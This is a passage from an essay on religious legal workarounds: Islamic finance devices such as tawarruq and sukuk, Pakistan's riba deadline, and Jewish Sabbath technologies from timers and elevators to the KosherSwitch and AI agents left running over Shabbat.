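In the last case, the customer is exposed to the market. If the price of the metal falls 3 percent before he finds a buyer, he gets 9,700 against a debt of 10,600. If it rises 10 percent, he gets 11,000, which is more than he owes. He might also decide to keep the metal. None of this can easily happen when the bank has arranged the resale in advance, so the unplanned resale passes the real-possibility test, while the organised one fails or nearly fails it.

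The classical consensus is less solid than defenders of tawarruq sometimes suggest. Ibn Taymiyya rejected even the unplanned resale because the customer still wanted only cash. Al-Jarhi (2007), in *Organized Tawarruq*, calls it a common error to say that most jurists approved of individual tawarruq. Ahmed and Aleshaikh find explicit approval among later Hanafi and Hanbali jurists, but for the Maliki and Shafi'i schools they infer approval from what the jurists wrote about the double sale.

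### The rulings of 2003 and 2009

The Muslim World League, an organisation based in Mecca, has an academy of jurists that had already approved genuine tawarruq. At its meeting of 13 to 17 December 2003, the academy considered what some banks were selling under that name and forbade it. The Arabic text of the ruling, which IslamOnline reproduces, gives three reasons. If the seller undertakes to resell the goods for the customer, or to find him a buyer, the arrangement comes close to the forbidden double sale. In many cases nobody takes possession of the goods in the way the law requires. And the sales are mostly a formality through which the bank provides cash and receives more in return.

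The academy also described a real buyer as someone who takes possession of the goods, bears the risk of their loss, and then tries to sell them for cash, with no guarantee of success. That uncertainty is a burden to a customer who needs money quickly, and the bank's service consists largely of removing it.

In April 2009 the Jeddah academy that had ruled on binding promises in murabaha reached the same conclusion. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Essence and Types of Tawaruq (Fiqh Compliant vs Bank Structured)* (2009) permits customers to arrange their own resale to a third party. It forbids organised tawarruq and the reverse form used for deposits, and describes both as a trick for exchanging cash now for a larger debt later. The academy advised Islamic banks to consider setting up funds for interest-free loans, so that people who needed cash would not have to resort to tawarruq.

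Both rulings cover arrangements based on custom as well as those written into the contract. A bank therefore cannot avoid the rulings by deleting the agency clause if every customer knows that the bank will sell the metal for him. Al-Shafi'i, who judged contracts by their stated terms, would have found this hard to accept. But he worried that suspicion might ruin an honest trader, and jurists have much better evidence than suspicion when a bank processes the same pair of sales for every customer.

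A third body had issued a rule between these two. The Accounting and Auditing Organization for Islamic Financial Institutions (AAOIFI), the industry's standard-setter in Bahrain, decided in 2006 that a bank should neither resell the goods for the customer nor arrange for someone else to do so. It made an exception where regulations prevent the customer from selling except through the bank, in which case he may appoint the bank once he has received the goods, "actually or impliedly". A bank that wanted to continue as before would look first at that exception and at the word "impliedly".

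### Why some jurists still permit it

Defenders of organised tawarruq argue that commercial dealings are lawful unless a text forbids them, and that no text mentions tawarruq. Abdullah al-Mani', who made this argument to the Muslim World League's academy in 2003, also appealed to necessity, since tawarruq financed essential needs such as a government's trade deficit. Mohamed Ali Elgari cited the report about the dates of Khaybar as evidence that form matters more than substance. Ahmed and Aleshaikh reply that the agent in that report wanted different dates, not cash, an objection that critics of the double sale could also make.

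The first defence seems to me the weakest, because critics say that the sequence of sales is riba, which the texts do forbid. The argument from necessity deserves a more serious answer. People do need cash for purposes that murabaha cannot serve, and a fund for interest-free loans needs someone willing to forgo a return. The Jeddah academy's recommendation is sound religious advice, but it leaves most of the commercial demand unmet.

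Habil applies his test of the seller's liability to both murabaha and tawarruq. Murabaha passes because the customer wants the car and may need to hold the bank liable as its seller, while tawarruq fails because nobody wants the metal. The test would still allow a good deal of Islamic finance.

The rulings did not end organised tawarruq. Ahmed and Aleshaikh describe it as extensive, particularly in some Gulf countries, and as inconsistent with both the 2009 ruling and AAOIFI's standard. Neither they nor the academies quantify it, so its share of Islamic finance is uncertain. Malaysia's central bank permits it under conditions set out in a December 2018 policy document, according to Maher Saham's *Tawarruq in Islamic Finance*. A jurist who responded to the 2009 ruling in Islamic Finance News' *Strengthen the practice, rather than prohibiting it* took a similar approach.

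### How sukuk pay like bonds

Sukuk raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. AAOIFI's first standard on them, in 2003, defined them as certificates representing part ownership of assets or ventures. An investor in a building can therefore receive rent instead of interest.

In a typical lease structure, a company that wants to raise 100 million for five years sets up a separate entity. The entity sells certificates to investors for 100 million and uses the money to buy the company's head office. It then leases the building back to the company for 5 million a year and passes the rent to the investors. The company also promises to repurchase the building after five years for 100 million. Investors therefore receive 5 million a year and then their capital, which is what a five-year bond at 5 percent would pay.

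Because of the promise to repurchase at face value, the amount the investors get back does not depend on what the building is worth. If it is worth only 70 million after five years, they still receive 100 million. If it is worth 130 million, the company keeps the gain.

Specialists call this kind of sukuk asset-based. The investors have a beneficial interest in the building, but in practice they depend on the company's ability to pay. In asset-backed sukuk, the company sells the building outright. Legal title passes to the entity that holds it for the investors, who then have no claim on the company's other property. The table is based on the assumption that asset-backed investors recover whatever the building sells for.

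| Event | Asset-based sukuk | Asset-backed sukuk |
|---|---|---|
| The building is worth 70 million at the end | The company pays 100 million | Investors recover 70 million |
| The building is worth 130 million at the end | The company pays 100 million | Investors recover 130 million |
| The company fails while the building is worth 100 million | Investors share what is left with other unsecured creditors | Investors keep the building |

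Fully asset-backed sukuk are rare. *Balancing Shariah Authenticity and Market Stability* (2025) gives the example of East Cameron Gas, which raised money in the United States in 2006 against an oil and gas asset. When the issuer went bankrupt, investors had to recover what they could from that asset. Most investors have preferred to rely on the issuer's credit, although this weakens the religious case for the certificates.

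### Usmani's criticism and the Dana Gas dispute

In 2007 Taqi Usmani, the jurist whose rules for murabaha many banks had stretched, estimated that 85 percent of the sukuk on the market were not genuinely compliant with Sharia, because repurchase promises guaranteed the investors' capital. Habil, who draws on Usmani's paper, describes the promise as a way to avoid redeeming the certificates at their market price. He also cites Usmani's explanation for this: when Islamic banks were few and struggling, their Sharia boards had approved some deals closer to legal devices than to genuine Islamic finance.

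AAOIFI responded in 2008 with guidance that discouraged fixed-price repurchase promises in partnership sukuk. Issuance slowed for a time. Some issuers began to redeem partnership sukuk at a variable amount, but most of the market moved to leases, where rent is a lawful fixed payment. Many lease sukuk still included a binding promise to buy the asset back at face value, so the guidance changed the contracts issuers used more than it changed what investors received.

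In 2017, ten years after Usmani's criticism, Dana Gas, an energy company in the United Arab Emirates, used a similar objection to try to avoid paying investors. It argued that its own sukuk did not comply with Sharia and that it therefore owed nothing on them. If the argument had succeeded, investors would have borne the cost of a defect in the company's own documents. The dispute ended in a restructuring, and *Balancing Shariah Authenticity and Market Stability* counts it among the Gulf defaults in which the issuer ultimately paid investors much as if they had held conventional debt. Like the borrowers in the English murabaha cases, Dana Gas raised the religious objection when it wanted to stop paying. That motive doesn't make the objection wrong, and Usmani had made a similar one when he had no debt to avoid.

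Habil reports that courts in the Emirates judged several murabaha contracts by their substance rather than their form after a 1995 order banned bank loans without adequate security. In October 2006 the country's Federal Supreme Court held that one such contract was a fiction concealing a loan. Because the courts treated these deals as unsecured loans, they rejected the Islamic banks' claims for repayment. Investors therefore have a practical reason, as well as a religious one, to want a contract's status settled before they invest.

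### Draft Standard 62

AAOIFI next tried to tie sukuk more closely to their assets. Its Standard 59, from 2021, led issuers to add clauses that required a higher proportion of tangible assets and dissolved the sukuk early in certain circumstances. The credit-rating agency Fitch Ratings found that the standard did not fundamentally change structures that had the economic effect of conventional bonds. Issuers could maintain the required proportion of tangible assets and still promise to return investors' capital.

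In early November 2023 the organisation published a more ambitious draft, Standard 62. Siddiqui and Tahsin (2025) describe its main provisions in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. The entity that issues the sukuk would take legal title to the assets and hold them only for the investors' benefit. Tradable sukuk would have to represent identifiable assets, a significant part of them physical. In sukuk based on partnership, issuers could no longer guarantee returns or promise to repurchase at a fixed price. Siddiqui and Tahsin welcome the draft and add that some scholars read it as allowing a trust to hold the assets where tax or property law makes a full transfer difficult.

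Bankers and investors objected that transferring land can trigger taxes and that some countries restrict foreign ownership of it. They also argued that governments may be unable or unwilling to hand over airports and ports, and that a fund restricted to fixed-income investments might have to stop buying sukuk if their value began to depend on a building. Naoufal (2026), writing in the accountancy magazine *AB*, adds that banks would probably have to revalue genuinely asset-backed sukuk as prices moved, which would make their earnings more volatile. International accounting rules often allow banks to carry a bond at a stable value.

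The objections about tax and land law would apply to any transfer of property, even a sincere one. The objection about fixed income is more revealing. Amol Shitole, a fund manager in the Gulf, told Bloomberg that strict implementation would "materially change the nature of sukuk" by making them less like bonds. A transfer of title would not matter so much to investors who already bore the risks of ownership. The standard's opponents therefore agree with Usmani that investors had bought something like a bond, but they don't see that as a fault.

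AAOIFI retreated in stages. In an April 2025 press release, it said that the standard was still a draft and that its jurists were amending it after industry comments. Later that year a banker told Zawya (2025) that the organisation had postponed the standard, leaving the market on "much calmer ground". Then its secretary general, Omar Mustafa Ansari, told Bloomberg, "We have put it on hold." EnterpriseAM's *AAOIFI delays Standard 62 rollout amid growing concerns over its appeal* reports that he planned at least one more round of consultation with central banks, issuers, rating agencies and lawyers. Ansari still insisted that sukuk "can never be a conventional bond". According to IFN Investor, existing sukuk would probably be exempt from the final version, and new ones would have a transition period.

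Naoufal reports that AAOIFI still described the standard as a draft as of June 2026. Even a final version would not bind everyone. Bahrain and Oman require their Islamic banks to follow AAOIFI's Sharia standards, but Malaysia, the largest sukuk market, relies on its own religious councils. In Saudi Arabia the standards are voluntary but serve as a benchmark (Issa, Doulai and Nsouli, 2026, *Impact of AAOIFI's Shariah Standard No 62 on Saudi Arabia*). Issuers who dislike the new rules could sell to investors who don't insist on them. A portfolio manager quoted by EnterpriseAM notes that AAOIFI keeps no official record of which sukuk meet its standards.

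The compromise under discussion late in 2025 would let sukuk pay like debt while the issuer is solvent and give investors the rights of owners if it defaults. In the example of the head office, investors would still receive 100 million when the building was worth 70 million, provided the company could pay. If the company failed, they could take the building, which asset-based investors cannot do now. But they would not bear a fall in the building's value unless the company defaulted, so the compromise answers only part of Usmani's criticism. How much these rights would help investors is also unclear. Bashar Al Natoor of Fitch told Naoufal that courts in the main sukuk markets have hardly tested such claims.

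### Pakistan's deadline

Pakistan has gone beyond standards and made ending riba a constitutional duty. According to Salaam Gateway's *Pakistan's push for interest-free banking faces challenges*, the Federal Shariat Court, which reviews laws for conformity with Islam, ruled in April 2022 that the whole banking system must eliminate riba by the end of 2027. In October 2024, Parliament wrote the deadline of 1 January 2028 into the constitution through the 26th Amendment. Dawn's editorial *Islamic banking* (2026) notes that many saw this provision as a concession to win religious parties' support for the amendment as a whole.

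*Pakistan Plans Full Shift To Islamic, Interest-Free Financing From 2028* (Bilal, 2026) summarises the plan that the Finance Ministry published in mid-2026. From January 2028, federal and provincial governments will raise all new money through Islamic contracts. Existing loans will keep their original terms until they mature, and Islamic instruments will then replace them. A new company will hold public assets so that the government can issue sukuk against them. The central bank is also developing three- and six-month sukuk for banks that need short-term investments.

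Interest will therefore continue after the constitutional deadline for ending it. The government budgeted over 8 trillion rupees for interest in 2026–27, nearly half of all federal spending, and more than 70 percent of its interest payments go to domestic banks. Geo News' *Pakistan's trillion-rupee interest burden to persist beyond 2028 riba deadline* (2026) notes that these banks must become Islamic institutions but will keep collecting interest on the government's old bonds. According to the article, someone may ask the courts whether this violates the constitution. The ministry's wish to honour old contracts is understandable, since refusing to pay would amount to default.

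Most foreign-owned banks may keep selling conventional products beside Islamic ones. Dawn's editorial asks why Pakistani-owned banks should not have the same freedom. It also complains that the plan avoids the question of whether modern bank interest is riba, which scholars and economists still dispute.

There are signs of rapid change. Islamic banking had grown to 29 percent by August 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *SBP to offer fresh remittance incentives* (2026). Sukuk issuance had reached 1.8 trillion rupees, only about a twentieth of the 37 trillion in conventional domestic public debt that Dawn calls the biggest obstacle to conversion.

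Whether conversion changes more than the contracts depends on the part of the system. Suppose a bank holds a government bond that matures in March 2028, and the government replaces it with a sukuk that pays rent on a motorway. If the rent equals the old interest and the government promises to buy the motorway back at face value, the bank receives the same money from the same taxpayers. The bank's rights would differ if the government failed to pay, but governments are reluctant to let creditors take public roads. Siddiqui and Tahsin, one of whom works for a bank that sells Islamic products, maintain that Pakistan's sovereign sukuk already follow many of the core principles of Standard 62.

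The central bank went further in June 2026, when it told Islamic banking institutions to stop making loan-based placements with their conventional parent banks, according to Daily Pakistan's *SBP directs Islamic banks to stop loan-based placements with conventional banks* (2026). A customer who chose an Islamic account to avoid interest would probably care more about that rule than about the wording of his contract, because the rule affects where his money goes.

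Some of the country's religious authorities would still object even if every bank converted on time. Habil cites a joint fatwa, in circulation by 2009, in which more than 30 Pakistani muftis declared the current system of Islamic banking unlawful. If the muftis are right, a bank could replace all its loans with murabaha, tawarruq and sukuk before January 2028 and still be dealing in what the constitution forbids.

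## Sabbath devices, from timers to AI agents

Workarounds for interest change who owns an asset or who bears a loss, but the Sabbath laws forbid acts, so workarounds for them have to change what a person does. Suppose a family wants the dining-room light to go off at 11 on Friday night. Nearly all Orthodox authorities forbid the parents to flip the switch at 11, but allow them to set a timer on Friday afternoon that turns the light off at the same time.

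### Why the switch is off limits

The Talmud has no precedent for electricity, so rabbis had to find an existing category of forbidden work (melakhah) that covered it. Incandescent bulbs were the easiest to classify, because Maimonides had ruled that heating a metal bar to temper it counts as lighting a fire, and a bulb heats a metal filament until it glows. According to Yeshivat Har Etzion's *1879*, the commonly accepted ruling is that switching on such a bulb breaks biblical law, and most authorities classify the act as kindling. Switching it off to get darkness is usually only a rabbinic offence.

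An electric fan is harder to classify because nothing in it glows. Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz, a twentieth-century authority known as the Chazon Ish, considered closing a circuit a form of building, since it completes the appliance. Shlomo Zalman Auerbach replied that people open and close a circuit all day, as they do a door, and that shutting a door is not building. *The Use of Electricity on Shabbat* (2025) makes the same argument and adds the example of unfolding a chair. Auerbach found no prohibition on electricity that produces neither light nor heat. He still told people to avoid it except in urgent need, because observant Jews had long avoided it and because he feared that people who used it would also switch on light bulbs.

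*GramaChip Technologies* (2019), published by the American kosher-certification agency Star-K, gives a typical summary, in which biblical law forbids using electric devices that produce fire, heat or light, and rabbinic law forbids using the rest. The difference matters to anyone designing a workaround because rabbinic prohibitions allow more exceptions for illness and other needs.

### The ladder from direct act to no act

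Two respected rabbis argued that flipping a switch was only grama, or indirect causation. Yechiel Michel Epstein said so about festivals in 1903, and Tzvi Pesach Frank, the chief rabbi of Jerusalem, made a similar argument in 1934. The Jewish Link's *How Kosher Is the Kosher Switch?* recounts that the young Auerbach disputed this at length in a 1935 book. Later authorities overwhelmingly agreed with him that a person who flips a switch turns on the light directly.

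Designers of Sabbath devices therefore try to replace a direct act with grama, or with a result that the law does not attribute to anything a person did on the Sabbath. Flipping a switch is a direct act. A householder who puts jars of water in the path of a fire is using grama. The darkness that follows when a timer cuts the power is a result of the third kind, which is the furthest from a direct act.

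The Shulchan Arukh permits the jars of water, but Moses Isserles, whose sixteenth-century notes accompany the code, limited deliberate grama to cases of loss. Later authorities applied his limit to all 39 categories of work, but also allowed grama for other great needs, even when nobody's life is in danger. *In Memory of Rav Yisrael Rozen zt”l* (Jachter, 2017) suggests that grama is limited because people could otherwise do all their work indirectly, and nothing would remain of the Sabbath.

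In the Talmud's best-known case of delayed causation, a man ties up his victim in the desert at night, and the next day's sun kills the victim. The killing is indirect because the sun was not there when the man tied the knots. The Chazon Ish used this case to let dairy farmers attach a milking machine to a cow on the Sabbath while no current was flowing and leave a timer to start it. He did so because unmilked cows suffer and their owners lose money.

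Joseph B. Soloveitchik, a leading American authority, rejected the comparison because the sun was absent when the killer acted, while the electricity is already running when the farmer attaches the machine. Jachter replies that the natural forces that bring the sunrise were also at work during the night, so the electricity driving the timer should not count against the farmer.

### Timers and elevators

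Rabbis did not accept timers at once. In the classic talmudic cases, a process starts before the Sabbath and continues into it, as when a farmer opens an irrigation channel on Friday, but a timer starts or stops something on the Sabbath itself. Some rabbis compared timers to a water mill left grinding overnight, which the Babylonian rabbi Rava had forbidden because the noise dishonoured the day and neighbours might think the owner was running the mill.

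Those objections faded as timers spread, according to *Can I Let My AI Agent Run on Shabbat*, an answer published by the Hasidic movement Chabad. When a light goes off by itself, people no longer assume that someone has broken the Sabbath. Popularity thus helped make the timer acceptable, although it can make an indirect method lose its exemption. Changing the timer on the Sabbath is a separate matter, and a standard handbook that Auerbach helped write allows people to make certain timers turn on a light sooner, but only in great need.

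A Sabbath elevator also follows a program. As Religion News Service described it, the car usually stops at every floor for 20 to 30 seconds on the way up and down, so nobody has to press a button. In 2001 Israel passed a law requiring many buildings with more than one elevator to equip one for the Sabbath.

Even if a passenger presses no buttons, her weight can affect how an elevator runs. Rabbi Halperin, the director of Jerusalem's Institute for Science and Halacha, studied the question for 17 years and concluded that a passenger's weight contributes significantly to the car's descent but not to its ascent. In a very tall building, extra weight on the way down can even make the motor generate electricity and feed it into the electric company's lines. Halperin held the descending passenger responsible for the effects on the motor and lamps, and designed a system to avoid them. The Jerusalem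 Post's *Ask the Rabbi* summarises the reply from Auerbach and two specialists in technology and halakha, Yisrael Rozen and Zev Lev. They argued that the passenger neither intends these effects nor causes them in the way the law requires, since the elevator would make the trip without her.

In the autumn of 2009, several of the most senior ultra-Orthodox rabbis in Israel opposed Sabbath elevators. Karelitz, Kanievsky and colleagues (2009), in *Psak Halochoh*, wrote that engineers had convinced them that riding up or down causes work of a kind the Torah forbids. They warned the public not to rely on any institute's certificate. Yosef Shalom Elyashiv, perhaps the most influential authority in the country, added a separate sentence saying, without giving a reason, that in his opinion one should not use Sabbath elevators in either direction.

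The heads of both Israeli technology institutes said they knew of no change in elevators that would justify a new ruling. Rozen suspected that someone had misled the rabbis. The Jewish Chronicle's *Move to outlaw Shabbat lifts* quotes sources close to Elyashiv who denied that he had signed. About six weeks later, Ynetnews' *Rabbi Elyashiv to authorize Shabbat elevators* reported that he was expected to permit the elevators for elderly, sick and pregnant people. Rabbis who met him had concluded that a passenger going up does not increase the current. One of them argued that even if she did, the increase would not legally count as her act because she is entirely passive. The rabbi who requested the meeting had complained that the ban lowered the value of apartments on high floors.

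Passengers could not check any of this. Whether they were breaking the Sabbath depended partly on measurements of a motor they never saw, and the experts disagreed about what those measurements meant.

### Zomet's phone and the festival oven

The Zomet Institute, which Rozen founded in the West Bank settlements south of Jerusalem, brings rabbis and engineers together to adapt technology to halakha. One of its best-known products is the "grama phone", which sends out an electric pulse about every ten seconds to detect whether someone has lifted the receiver. On an ordinary phone, lifting the receiver itself completes a circuit. If a soldier picks up the grama phone four seconds after a pulse, nothing happens for another six seconds, until the next pulse detects the change and the circuit closes. The absent pulse corresponds to the absent sun in the talmudic case. The Israeli army has bought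 hundreds of these phones for tasks that are essential but not matters of life and death.

Zomet also uses a method in which the user raises or lowers a current that is already flowing. This doesn't open or close the circuit, so it avoids the Chazon Ish's objection that closing a circuit counts as building. The Jewish Link calls this approach interesting but controversial. Observant households generally avoid changing a current this way unless they need to, even in appliances with no glowing parts, although written rulings give them little reason to avoid it in those appliances.

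Zomet makes wheelchairs, hospital equipment and security devices for situations in which ordinary grama would be allowed. Jachter describes a former student, now a rabbi, whose congregation included disabled people who wanted Zomet's wheelchairs and chair lifts. The student hesitated because of Soloveitchik's view, and Jachter encouraged him to permit them. One difficulty was a medieval ruling by Asher ben Yehiel, known as the Rosh, that the leniency for grama does not cover a system that normally works by indirect causation. Jachter answers that people don't normally operate wheelchairs by indirect causation. That is true while the Sabbath models are rare, but the argument would be harder to make for a successful mass-market device.

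Jewish law permits cooking on festivals, though not on the Sabbath, so a cook may want to change the temperature of an oven that is already on. General Electric introduced a "Sabbath mode" in 2000 and has put it on more than 150 cooking appliances, according to 99% Invisible's *Sabbath Mode*. In the version that caused a dispute, the oven checks its settings at random, and the heating element responds 15 to 25 seconds after the cook presses a key.

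Moshe Heinemann, Star-K's rabbinic administrator, allowed people to press the keys on festivals. He relied on Isserles, who allowed people on a festival to put a candle where the wind would later blow it out, and whose ruling did not mention loss or need. In mid-2008, leading authorities in Israel and North America, including Elyashiv, forbade pressing the keys. According to an essay on Sefaria, one of them, Moshe Sternbuch, was especially worried because so many electronic devices could work by grama. The essay argues that if Heinemann's reasoning were correct, families could use a grama phone for everyday calls on every festival.

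Star-K is stricter about the Sabbath itself. It says grama should technically be allowed for appliances that produce no heat or light, since the prohibition on them is only rabbinic. Star-K still forbids this use because it denigrates the day, except for sick or frail people who have no alternative. Such a person may, for example, use a stairlift to get from her bedroom to the dining room.

### The KosherSwitch

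In April 2015 the inventor Menashe Kalati asked the public for $50,000 to start manufacturing a light switch meant for every observant home. According to JTA, a Jewish news agency, he raised more than $45,000 in three days. When his switch is off, a piece of plastic blocks pulses of light inside it. Turning the switch on moves the plastic, which is not connected to anything electrical, and the lamp comes on only after a pulse gets through.

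Kalati added chance to the delay. Each time a pulse is due, the device picks a number below 100 and sends the pulse only if the number passes a randomly set threshold. If the pulse arrives, the device runs a second test of the same kind before it turns on the lamp, so in theory the user could wait for days.

In practice the wait is likely to be short. If each test succeeded half the time, the lamp would have a one-in-four chance of coming on in each cycle. The chance that it was still off would fall to about 6 percent after ten cycles and 0.3 percent after twenty. On the real-possibility test, the lamp could stay off at any given moment, but a user who leaves the switch on is almost certain to get light eventually.

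Kalati said that his switch did not rely on grama. The fundraising page, quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *The Kosher Switch* (2015), promised "complete electro-mechanical isolation" and several layers of uncertainty, so that Jewish law would not regard the user as having caused the result. In *KosherSwitch*, Braun describes the principle behind such devices as "preventing the prevention", meaning that the machine would do the work by default and the user only disables whatever was stopping it. Halperin's institute had already built a "Gerama Switch" based on the same idea, but without Kalati's random tests.

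Whether this works depends on what makes an indirect act permissible, and authorities have four main theories about that. The Jewish Link compares both switches with each theory:

| An indirect act is permissible if | Gerama Switch | KosherSwitch |
|---|---|---|
| The result follows after a delay | Passes | Passes |
| The result is not certain to follow | Fails | Passes |
| People do not normally do the work this way | Fails | Fails |
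| The force that does the work is not yet in motion | Fails | Fails |

Soloveitchik held the last theory, and the KosherSwitch fails it because the device is always running, ready for someone to move the plastic. Several major authorities held the third, and people normally turn on lights by flipping a switch. Kalati's side expected the KosherSwitch to become standard in every home, which would make using it even more normal.

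Lev reported a ruling by Auerbach that a method people use only on the Sabbath does not count as the normal one. The ruling could apply to the KosherSwitch, which has a separate Sabbath mode. The Jewish Link finds that hard to accept, because the user moves an ordinary-looking switch every week and the light comes on. Elyashiv also reportedly disagreed with Auerbach.

### Need, convenience and the spirit of the day

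Zomet rejected the KosherSwitch, although its own phones and wheelchairs also put a delay between the user and the current. Rozen, still its head, wrote that no Orthodox rabbi had permitted this method "for pure convenience". His position is consistent, because Isserles' rule makes need a condition of the permission. A nurse who has to reach a doctor may use a grama phone, but a man who wants to read in bed has no comparable claim to a grama lamp, even if the circuit is the same.

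Kalati's video also featured endorsements from rabbis, some of whom disowned them. Yehoshua Neuwirth, whom the video quoted first, wrote that he had never considered permitting such a switch except for sick people or security. The Jewish Link lists four others who denied approving the switch for common use. The Orthodox Union's *Is the KosherSwitch Kosher?* (2015) stated that the organisation did not endorse the product and that its authorities had not yet taken a position.

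Mordechai Hecht, a rabbi who appears in the video, told JTA that disputes over halakha are often about money and that "everyone has an agenda". Zomet makes Sabbath devices of its own, so his suspicion isn't absurd. But Halperin's institute had restricted its own switch in the same way, even though it believed the switch avoided grama altogether. It feared that visitors who saw the switch in use would conclude that any switch was allowed. Kalati's side replied that the KosherSwitch looks very different from a normal switch. That may be true in Israel, but The Jewish Link points out that American switches come in many shapes and that the KosherSwitch looks like a dimmer.

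These technical objections concern what the user caused, whether he had a sufficient need, or what observers might wrongly infer. An engineer could try to meet some of them with a longer delay or a switch that looks less like an ordinary one. No redesign could meet the objection of Noach Oelbaum, another rabbi in the video. His son said he believed that the switch involves no technical violation but desecrates the spirit of the Sabbath.

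The second kind of objection is a matter of religious law as well as taste. Braun, who sits on the rabbinical court of Crown Heights in Brooklyn, calls denigration of the Sabbath "a very serious halachic issue". Nahmanides had likewise treated rest as a biblical command in its own right.

Supporters can answer that the existing alternatives are not especially spiritual either. Many observant Jews hint to a non-Jew that a light needs turning off, because they are not allowed to ask directly, and Kalati's video mocks the awkwardness of doing this with a stranger in the street. Hecht thought the real question was whether the invention could "enhance the Shabbos". Supporters could add that timers once faced similar complaints, and few people now think they spoil the Sabbath.

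The comparison with timers is the supporters' best argument, but a timer still restricts its users. A family has to decide on Friday when the light will go off, and if guests stay late, they finish the evening in the dark. With a KosherSwitch, the family could change its mind at any time, and the main difference from using a light on a weekday would be a short wait.

All these devices are designed to give the user the result he wants while weakening or removing the link between that result and anything he does on the Sabbath. Human sign-off does the opposite by adding a person's act to a result that a machine has already reached. Unlike the owner of the cow and calf in the ha'arama about the pit, the Sabbath user doesn't have to announce a purpose he lacks. The timer really does turn off the light, so the dispute is about whether that is enough to permit its use.

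### Nevins on autonomous machines

Timers and Sabbath elevators follow a fixed schedule, but an AI-guided machine can recognise a user, prompt her for instructions and choose how to carry them out. In *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, Nevins (2019) considered whether a Jew is responsible for the work such a machine does on the Sabbath. The law committee of the Conservative movement, a non-Orthodox denomination that still treats halakha as binding, approved his ruling by 18 votes to none.

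He begins with the law of agency. If one person tells another to steal an ox, the thief is liable, because he should have obeyed God and not the man who sent him. According to the Talmud, this holds only if the agent has obligations of his own and is free to refuse. A courtyard, which can acquire property for its owner when something lands in it, meets neither condition, so responsibility stays with the owner. An AI system also meets neither condition, so on this reasoning it is the user's tool and its work counts as his.

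The law of damages suggests a more lenient answer. Nahmanides distinguished an animal pulling a plough, which the farmer controls by its yoke, from a donkey that carries a load and walks on its own. Two Israeli rabbis, Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka, applied this distinction to damage by self-driving cars. The passenger names a destination, but the car turns and brakes on its own.

Nevins takes a position between the two. A user who speaks a request to the machine doesn't supply or even foresee all the information it will use, so he has not done the work directly. But the work follows immediately from the request, which makes him partly responsible. Nevins therefore forbids such requests at the lowest level of rabbinic prohibition, called *shvut*, much as Jews may not ask a non-Jew to work for them. Typing the instruction would be worse, because it falls under the biblical ban on writing.

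The prohibition on spoken requests is rabbinic, so other needs can override it. Nevins would let a frail or disabled person ride in an autonomous vehicle within the distance that Jews may travel on the Sabbath, but he would not let anyone use the exception to order services for the following week. Arranging the machine's work before the Sabbath is permissible even without a special need, as long as people understand that the work was prearranged and it does not undermine the experience of the day.

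By this reasoning, the more a machine decides for itself, the less of its work the law attributes to the user, so a more capable assistant strengthens the technical case for leniency. Yet an assistant that can do a whole week's work on a Saturday threatens the day of rest more than a coffee maker does. Nevins relies on the separate duty to keep the day restful to guard against this threat.

Barmash (2019), in *Concurrence to Rabbi Daniel Nevins*, voted for the ruling but preferred to begin with Deuteronomy, where Israelites rest so that those who work for them may rest too, and with the long history of Jews relying on non-Jewish labour. She wanted guidelines for AI that drew on that history once the machines became sophisticated enough. She also adopted Nevins's warning about requests phrased as remarks. Someone who says "It would be good to have a cup of coffee" near a smart machine would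 "technically evade" a violation while substantially infringing the Sabbath.

### Leaving an agent to work through the Sabbath

In March 2026, Axios' *Can Jews run AI on Shabbat?* reported on a widely shared post asking whether a Jew could let his AI agent run over the Sabbath if he had written the last prompt on Friday afternoon. Dani Pattiz, a rabbinical student in the Reform movement, thought he could, since religious Jews already set up machines in advance. Nevins acknowledged the argument that machines don't have to rest. Axios added that some observant Jews might still avoid the practice because it could look like a violation.

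Suppose a programmer gives an agent a list of software faults at 4 p.m. on Friday and finds them repaired on Saturday night. As with a timer, his last act came before the Sabbath. Unlike a timer, the agent may decide at noon on Saturday to rewrite a part of the program he never mentioned. By Nevins's reasoning, that decision would be harder to attribute to the programmer. Because the agent can make such decisions, the programmer also cannot know on Friday exactly what work he has arranged.

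*Can I Let My AI Agent Run on Shabbat* adds the precedent of the vending machine. In the early twentieth century, some authorities forbade Jewish owners to leave one operating, because they would be parties to sales that took effect on the Sabbath. The accepted practice is more lenient, partly because the non-Jewish customer starts each purchase. Later authorities extended this leniency to online shops, although some objected that a seller who must still ship the goods remains involved. The precedent fits an agent that answers customers' orders better than one that buys things for its owner, because no customer starts those purchases.

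The Chabad answer says that an agent would be difficult to permit while using one for a task is still unusual, and that a noisy agent would remain a problem even after agents became common. Some authorities distinguish timers for household needs from automation that keeps a business running, which does more to weaken the atmosphere of the day. Even a silent agent might detract from the Sabbath if it visibly conducts its owner's affairs, so the answer advises readers to consult a rabbi about their own case.

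Braun discussed the question in a podcast announced in ChabadInfo's *May I Have An AI Agent Or Robot Perform Work For Me*. He considered whether the "noise" that troubled Rava means physical sound or public awareness that work is going on. If it means public awareness, a silent agent that posts messages under its owner's name all Saturday would make more "noise" than a dishwasher. He also asked whether rabbis should enact new restrictions on automated systems to protect the day's holiness.

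There is still little settled guidance on using AI on the Sabbath. An observant writer for the Jewish newspaper J. had an AI assistant that clipped news stories seven days a week, and found "almost nowhere to turn" for an answer about its work on Saturdays. The court of the Skver Hasidim in New York banned AI altogether in 2023, as part of its restrictions on the internet. JNS's *Do Shabbat rules apply to smart devices* describes a May 2026 symposium in Jerusalem where rabbis and scientists discussed how to keep the Sabbath amid smart homes and AI.

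Some programmers have acted without waiting for a ruling. Product Hunt's *Shabbat.md* presents a file format for instructing AI coding agents about the Sabbath and festivals. The programmer puts the file in his project to state what the agent may do while he is unavailable to supervise, and when it must stop. He cannot give approval on Saturday morning, so he has to decide on Friday whether an agent that needs it should wait for him or carry on alone.

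## Why workarounds persist and what they do to a prohibition

Critics have attacked religious workarounds for as long as believers have used them, and authorities have often tried to stop them, but new ones keep appearing. The usual explanation is that badly drafted rules leave a gap between their words and their purpose.

Leo Katz calls this the mismatch theory. His case against it begins with the point that believers do not accuse God of careless drafting. In his post on The Volokh Conspiracy, he adds examples in which drafting hardly matters. In the early 1980s, Poles protested against the suppression of the trade union Solidarity by strolling along the main promenade with their hats on backwards during the official news broadcast. A dictatorship does not need a well-drafted law to punish people, yet the government did not know how to respond. Katz also observes that people who dislike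 lying are often more comfortable misleading others without telling a lie, though no legislature wrote the rule they are getting around.

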